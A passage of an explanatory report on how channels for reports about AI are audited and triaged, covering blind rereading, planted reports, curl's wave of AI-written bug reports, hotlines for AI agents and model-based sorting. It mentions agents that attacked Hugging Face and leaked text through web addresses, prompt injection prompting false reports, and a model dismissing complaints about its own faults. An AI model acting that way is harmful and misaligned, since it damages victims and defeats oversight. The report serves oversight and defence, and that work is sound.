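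The auditors still work for the company. Gomez and colleagues say that hiring an outside firm would ease worries about independence but expose more sensitive information. They discuss a mixed arrangement in which a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists. They also cite earlier research on how hard it is to preserve independence in fast-moving, founder-led companies. If the founder dominates the board, reporting to the board may not help much.

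The EU's voluntary code of practice requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or a similar body. It doesn't require this to be an internal audit department. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that checks at AI developers went beyond particular models and security controls to how the company as a whole was run.

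### Rereading closed reports

All these arrangements deal with reports that somebody has noticed. To find out what intake staff have overlooked, a supervisor can have a second person reread some of the reports that staff closed. The second reader shouldn't know the first verdict, so the supervisor should mix in some reports that staff escalated. If the sample contained only closed reports, the reader could guess the verdict.

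Suppose the second reader reads 300 randomly chosen closed reports and finds none that are serious. If 1% of all closed reports were serious, a sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The supervisor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of closed reports are serious ones that were missed. Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation called the "rule of three". If a random sample of *n* cases contains none of the kind they are looking for, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

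An upper limit of 1% gives little assurance when serious reports are rare. In the earlier example, a channel received 10,000 reports, of which 50 were serious, and the screener closed about 9,458. One per cent of the closed reports is about 95, more than all the serious reports the channel received.

The table shows how often a random sample would contain no serious report, assuming that the second reader recognises every serious report she sees.

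| Who did the first reading | Serious reports among those closed | Chance that a sample of 300 contains none | Chance that a sample of 3,000 contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original screener | 5 of 9,458 | 85% | 15% |
| The stricter screener | 15 of 9,866 | 63% | 0.4% |
| Someone who closes everything unread | 50 of 10,000 | 22% | Almost zero |

An office that closed every report unread would therefore pass the smaller test more than one time in five. The larger test would almost certainly expose it, but 3,000 readings would take up much of the time that staff need for new reports. A quicker method is to reread every closed report that mentions an injury, a weapon or a break-in, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because a search for known dangers would miss the report from the mother whose son believes he is being followed.

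The second reader will also miss some serious reports. If she recognises only 70% of them and finds none in a sample of 300 closed reports, the upper limit on the share that were serious rises from 1% to about 1.4%. If a report leaves out the detail that would show it is serious, both readers will probably miss it, however large the sample. Phoning a few of the people whose reports staff closed would help find such cases.

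### Planted reports, appeals and published counts

An auditor can also submit invented reports of serious problems and track what happens to them. If she submits 20 and staff escalate 14, they have missed 30%. With only 20 reports, the true miss rate for reports of that kind could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, but even this rough estimate would be enough to identify a very bad channel. Getting a similar estimate by rereading closed reports would take far more work, because so few of them are serious.

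METR's work at Anthropic tested automated monitors in this way, since METR knew what it was trying to hide and could see whether the monitors detected it. Charnock and colleagues point out that such tests can set off false alerts and disrupt real work, and suggest that developers label the evaluators' activity so the resulting alerts can be filtered out. When an auditor plants reports, only she should have the list of them, and she must step in before anyone calls the police or accuses a company. The results will look too good if her reports are clearer than real ones. The man with the warfarin question wouldn't know to include the model version, so some of the planted reports should leave it out.

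Reporters can sometimes spot a mistake that no auditor would find. If a reader closes the warfarin report because she thinks the man was asking about a different drug, he can correct her, but only if someone tells him why she closed it. An appeal should go to a person who had no part in the first decision. Anonymous reporters could appeal through a two-way inbox. To keep the work manageable, a channel could allow one appeal per report and give priority to appeals that allege serious harm. OpenAI's policy for employees has no appeal, and people who complain to the EU's AI Office have no right to a decision on the merits.

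Published counts let outsiders see where reports stop. For the first quarter of NASA's ASRS, for example, Billings recorded 1,464 reports, 130 alerts sent by staff, 108 replies to those alerts, and 70 cases in which someone was taking action. An AI channel could publish how many reports it received, how many it closed, and how many described a problem that investigators confirmed. Anthropic and OpenAI have not committed to publish such figures, and California's yearly summaries will leave out reports from the public that nobody reviewed.

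Counts can also reward an office for investigating only the easiest cases or closing difficult reports early. Publishing the results of blind rereading alongside the counts would make both habits easier to detect, because the samples would include reports that staff had wrongly closed.

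## What changes when AI systems write or sort the reports?

NHTSA, NASA and the SEC built their channels for reports that people wrote and other people read. AI systems now write many reports, sometimes without a person asking them to, and can also be the first to read them.

### The flood at curl

Open-source maintainers have the longest experience with reports written by AI. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, still leads the small team that maintains it. In *The pressure*, he wrote that by May 2026 the team was receiving more than one report a day of a suspected security flaw. That was double the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024.

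curl's bug bounty, which began in April 2019, paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, a little over 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, largely because people submitted flaws that a language model had invented. In May 2025, Stenberg said the project had not seen a single valid report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025). The team stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for made-up reports.

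The invented flaws then almost disappeared, but the number of reports kept growing. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by April 2026 the confirmed share was back at 15% to 16%, with about twice as many reports as in 2025. Because the confirmed share had also tripled, there were roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix, so the valid reports created more work than the false ones had.

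Most of the improvement more likely came from models getting better at finding flaws than from the end of the bounty. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js have described the same shift from junk to useful reports, according to the trade publication etn.se's *New problem*. Money doesn't fully explain the earlier flood of reports, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid rewards and saw no comparable rise.

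The curl team coped by closing the channel for all of July 2026. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl summer of bliss* that anyone who found an emergency could wait until August or buy a support contract, since paying customers kept their service. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) later called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of one report sent to him privately during the month, which he ignored, and he couldn't yet say whether attackers had benefited.

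On 15 September, six weeks after the channel reopened, a researcher at Anthropic reported curl's most serious flaw since 2023. She had found it with the company's OSS Scanner, an AI service that searches open-source code. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. The timing was partly lucky, because a report sent on 1 July might have waited a month for the channel to reopen.

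### Why good writing stopped being a good sign

In December 2023 someone sent curl a tidy report, in proper English, describing a nonexistent flaw in how the program handled one type of connection. The report proposed a fix, and the sender had a decent reputation score on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the flaw, then asked the sender where it was. The sender gave several rounds of confused answers, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

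Intake staff used to be able to judge a report partly by how it was written. A detailed technical report took hours to write, and someone who had spent hours on a flaw usually understood it. Careless reports were short and vague, so staff could discard them quickly. A language model can now write a detailed report in seconds for someone who understands none of it, so staff have to examine the claim itself.

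The opposite shortcut, closing any report that sounds like a chatbot wrote it, would now be worse. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent, and that most were accurate but far too long. People also use AI to write in a language they don't speak well. The man with the warfarin question might ask a chatbot to turn his angry notes into a formal complaint. His complaint would still be true, unless the chatbot had filled a gap with a model version he never gave it.

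Staff also have to be careful when they count similar reports. Ten reports of the same bad answer are separate pieces of evidence if each person saw it themselves, but ten people who ask the same model to look for faults in the same product may send near-identical reports that all repeat one mistake.

### Fees, reputation scores and proof

Channels can respond by making reports harder to send, but each obstacle also keeps out some people with something true to say.

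| Response | Experience at curl | Who is most likely to be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Charge a fee | Considered and rejected | People with little money, and people who gain nothing by reporting |
| Use reputation scores | Not enough to stop bad reports | First-time reporters |
| Ask senders to declare AI use | Worked for three or four reports | Honest users of AI, if staff hold it against them |
| Ban senders of invented flaws | Banned people can open new accounts | People whose AI misled them once |
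| Ask for a reproduction of the flaw | Still in use | People who saw a failure once and can't repeat it |
| Stop paying rewards | In force since the end of January 2026 | Researchers who depend on the income |

A fee can fail to deter careless senders, though it seems fair to make them pay for the time they waste. Curl paid about $1,150 on average for a confirmed vulnerability, so a sender with a 5% chance of being right could expect about $57 per report. A $20 fee would not have deterred that sender, but it would probably deter the man with the warfarin question, who expects no payment. Stenberg objected that international payments and refunds are a burden to manage, and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

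Reputation scores work best when the same people report repeatedly. Most reports to curl come from people who have never written to the project before, and most members of the public who complain to an AI regulator are likely to be first-time reporters too. The figure for declaring AI use comes from the Linux news site LWN, which reports that people stopped admitting to it.

Staff can ask for a reproduction, which in software is usually a short script that triggers the flaw. They can then run the script instead of arguing about the text. AI has made these scripts easy to produce too, so a script no longer proves that the sender worked hard, but it is still useful as evidence of the flaw.

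Problems with chatbots are harder to reproduce because their answers vary. A researcher could supply the exact conversation, the model version and the number of failures in fifty attempts. A user who closed the app can't, and an engineer who reports that a manager ignored test results has nothing to reproduce. A channel could therefore require a reproduction from researchers who report flaws and invite, but not require, one from everyone else.

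Publishing reports is another way to share the work. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, as of June 2026, the team published every report after handling it, including those it rejected, so outsiders could check whether it had dismissed a real vulnerability. Since 26 October, the team has asked people to file less serious vulnerabilities in public from the start so that anyone can help assess them. This gives attackers a little more time to use a flaw before users have the fix. A regulator could hardly do the same with complaints that contain medical histories or employees' names, but it could remove those details and publish its reasons for closing the complaints.

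### Hotlines for AI agents

On 16 September 2026, Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* reported on two new hotlines where AI agents can report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen sobre conductas* says that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, created one of them, the AI Contact Hotline. He was one of the three people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

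His hotline is for agents with very limited internet access. Developers often let such agents fetch web pages but not send messages. An agent can still submit a report by requesting a page whose address contains the report's text. The hotline's computer receives the text as part of the request and can reply in the page it sends back.

The other service, the AI Agent Hotline, is for agents with full internet access, which can file a report with a one-line curl command. According to Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien*, the reports are meant for human researchers, people can use both hotlines too, and a sender can mark a report on the AI Agent Hotline as public. The AI Agent Hotline's website also has instructions that developers can copy into their own agents, which tell the agents to report credible evidence of break-ins or stolen logins immediately.

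The hotlines had registered three reports from agents, according to Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline*. Two concerned the Hugging Face incident and the third was not yet public. Heute doesn't say that anyone had verified them. Hugging Face had announced the attack two months before Euronews covered the hotlines, so an agent could have reported it after reading the news. Those two reports are therefore weak evidence that a hotline can give early warning.

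It is also unclear whether a hotline would have helped in July. Only five or six of the roughly 1,200 agents considered reporting what the others were doing, and none did. In a Google DeepMind experiment, though, agents complained to the organisers about cheating by other agents, so agents will sometimes report when they have a way to do it.

### What an agent's report proves

An agent can report another agent by mistake. For example, it may see the other agent probing a server and not know that the server's owner ordered a security test. Even rare mistakes can produce many false reports because developers run agents so many times. OpenAI's search for other victims covered billions of runs. If agents wrongly reported another agent once in 100,000 runs, a billion runs would produce 10,000 false reports.

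Someone can also cause an agent to send a false report. Because agents act on text they read, hidden instructions in a web page might lead one to accuse a company of an attack. Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* warns that reports could be manipulated and that people should verify them before relying on them. The French article *Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations* warns that a faulty or malicious agent could flood a hotline with false reports, which could bury a true one.

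Many matching reports from AI systems are weaker evidence than the same number from people. A developer may run a thousand copies of one model with the same instructions. If all of them read the same misleading log file, they may all report the same attack, and their reports would amount to a single piece of evidence.

Staff may not know whether an agent wrote a report. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier, a security expert, describes two unsolicited e-mails as "vaguely coherent". The sender of one claimed to be an AI agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. A person could have written that e-mail. If the claim was true, the sender had a reason to want something from Schneier.

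An agent's report is most useful when it helps staff find other evidence. If it gives a time, a network address and the commands the other agent ran, staff can ask the owner of the affected computer to search its logs. That check doesn't depend on the reporting agent's honesty or understanding. Staff may also need the developer's records, but a hotline run by a non-profit has no legal power to demand them.

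Developers also have reason to hesitate, because an agent that can put a report in a web address can put a customer's private data there too. Cadena 3 notes that rogue agents had used the same method to write messages on a German wiki. A developer that blocks this method will also block Greenblatt's hotline, unless it makes an exception for the hotline's address and monitors what agents send there.

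Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, objects to training agents to inform on others. He fears that people will feel they have to be careful what they tell an AI in case it calls the police, and he would rather give agents good examples of cooperation to imitate. His worry applies more to agents that report their users than to agents that report each other, although a report on another agent's work may easily include what a user asked for.

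### Letting software do the first reading

To sort reports with a language model, staff write instructions that define each category and severity level, usually with examples. Software sends the model these instructions with each report, and the model returns a category, a severity rating and perhaps a list of missing details. The software can rank the reports by severity rating or by having the model compare them in pairs. Software can also convert each report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Reports with similar numbers are often about the same thing, even when they are written in different languages, which helps staff find duplicates.

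Using a model to sort reports could save a lot of time. If a channel receives 10,000 reports and each takes three minutes to read, reading them all once takes 500 hours. Reading only the 2,000 that the model ranks highest takes 100 hours. A model can also reread every closed report when the threshold for escalation changes, which few offices could afford to have people do.

The savings depend on how well the model judges what is serious, and curl's experience offers some evidence. In early November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent the project 45 findings that it had rated as vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team agreed with only five of those ratings. Of the rest, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one came with a suggested fix that would have created the weakness it warned about. In an earlier scan, Anthropic's Mythos model had labelled five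 vulnerabilities "confirmed", and Stenberg's team upheld one.

The scanner therefore correctly detected a problem in 41 of 45 cases but was poor at judging whether the problem mattered. The comparison is a little harsh, because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg adds that human reporters are also bad at telling which flaws are vulnerabilities. The scanner was also rating flaws it had found itself, which differs somewhat from sorting other people's reports.

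These figures measure false alarms, but anyone running a channel that lets software close reports also needs to know how many serious ones it misses. *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, the slides for a February talk by Stenberg (2026), lists AI analysers that dismiss valid reports among the problems AI has brought, but gives no figure for how often this happens.

People may also word reports to influence the software that sorts them. A report could contain a hidden instruction to rate it as critical. A company that has to report an incident could run drafts of its notice through a model similar to the one that sorts reports until a draft gets a low rating. This would be a more systematic version of the car makers' "strange odor" wording.

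### When people follow the machine's mistake

Having a person check each rating works as a safeguard only if that person is willing to disagree with the software, and people often aren't. Researchers call the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it "automation bias".

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested it on 27 radiologists, in an experiment that the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious they looked. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

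In a smaller 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. The last two columns of the table cover scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when it was wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable with a false AI finding |
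|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. It protected the most experienced readers completely in the brain-scan study, but that result rests on 30 readings per group. In the mammogram study, even the most experienced readers got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. That study compared good advice with bad advice, not with no advice, so part of the gap in accuracy may come from correct suggestions helping readers. The review also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

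A warning may not be enough to prevent this. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong AI advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, describes the opposite error, "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject machine advice. Intake staff who have seen forty exaggerated ratings in a row might ignore the next one even if it is right.

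Intake staff may be even easier to mislead than radiologists. Most reports to a broad channel are minor, so software that labels nearly everything "minor" will usually be right. Staff will learn to trust it, much as the radiologists did after ten good suggestions.

A reviewer who usually copies the software's decision will catch few of the serious reports it misses. If the software misses 10% of serious reports, and the reviewer copies it four times in five and otherwise judges independently, missing 30%, then together they still miss 8.6%, even if either can escalate a report.

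The office could hide the software's rating from the reviewer, but then staff would have to read every report and would lose the 400 hours saved in the earlier example. A less time-consuming compromise is to let the software set the reading order and escalate reports, but never close one on its own. Staff would still read a random sample of the lowest-ranked reports, without knowing they were ranked low.

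### When a model sorts complaints about itself

If a developer sorts complaints with its own model, the fault that caused a complaint can also cause the model to dismiss it. For example, a model that treats warfarin and ibuprofen as a safe combination may rate a complaint about that advice as unfounded. Every similar complaint would get the same rating, so no person would see the pattern. Developers will still be tempted to use their own models because doing so is cheap and keeps the complaints inside the company.

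The problem is worse if the complaint is that the model deceives people. An engineer who reported signs of deception would be sending the evidence to the system she suspects. The developer also writes the sorting instructions, so even if the model deceives no one, the developer can reduce the number of complaints classified as serious by changing a sentence in them.

A small company can end up in the same position without noticing. The maker of the health app might buy a complaint-sorting service built on the same developer's model as its chatbot. To find out, it would need to ask the supplier which model the service uses.

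Using a different developer's model would help, but less than it seems to, because models trained on much of the same text may share some errors. The company would also have to show its complaints to a competitor, unless it can run the other model on its own computers. A simpler rule is to have a person read every complaint that alleges injury, deception or a break-in, whatever rating the model gives it. A keyword search can find many of these complaints and requires no knowledge of drugs.

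An auditor can test the rest by planting complaints about the model's known faults and comparing its ratings of them with its ratings of equally serious complaints about another company's product.
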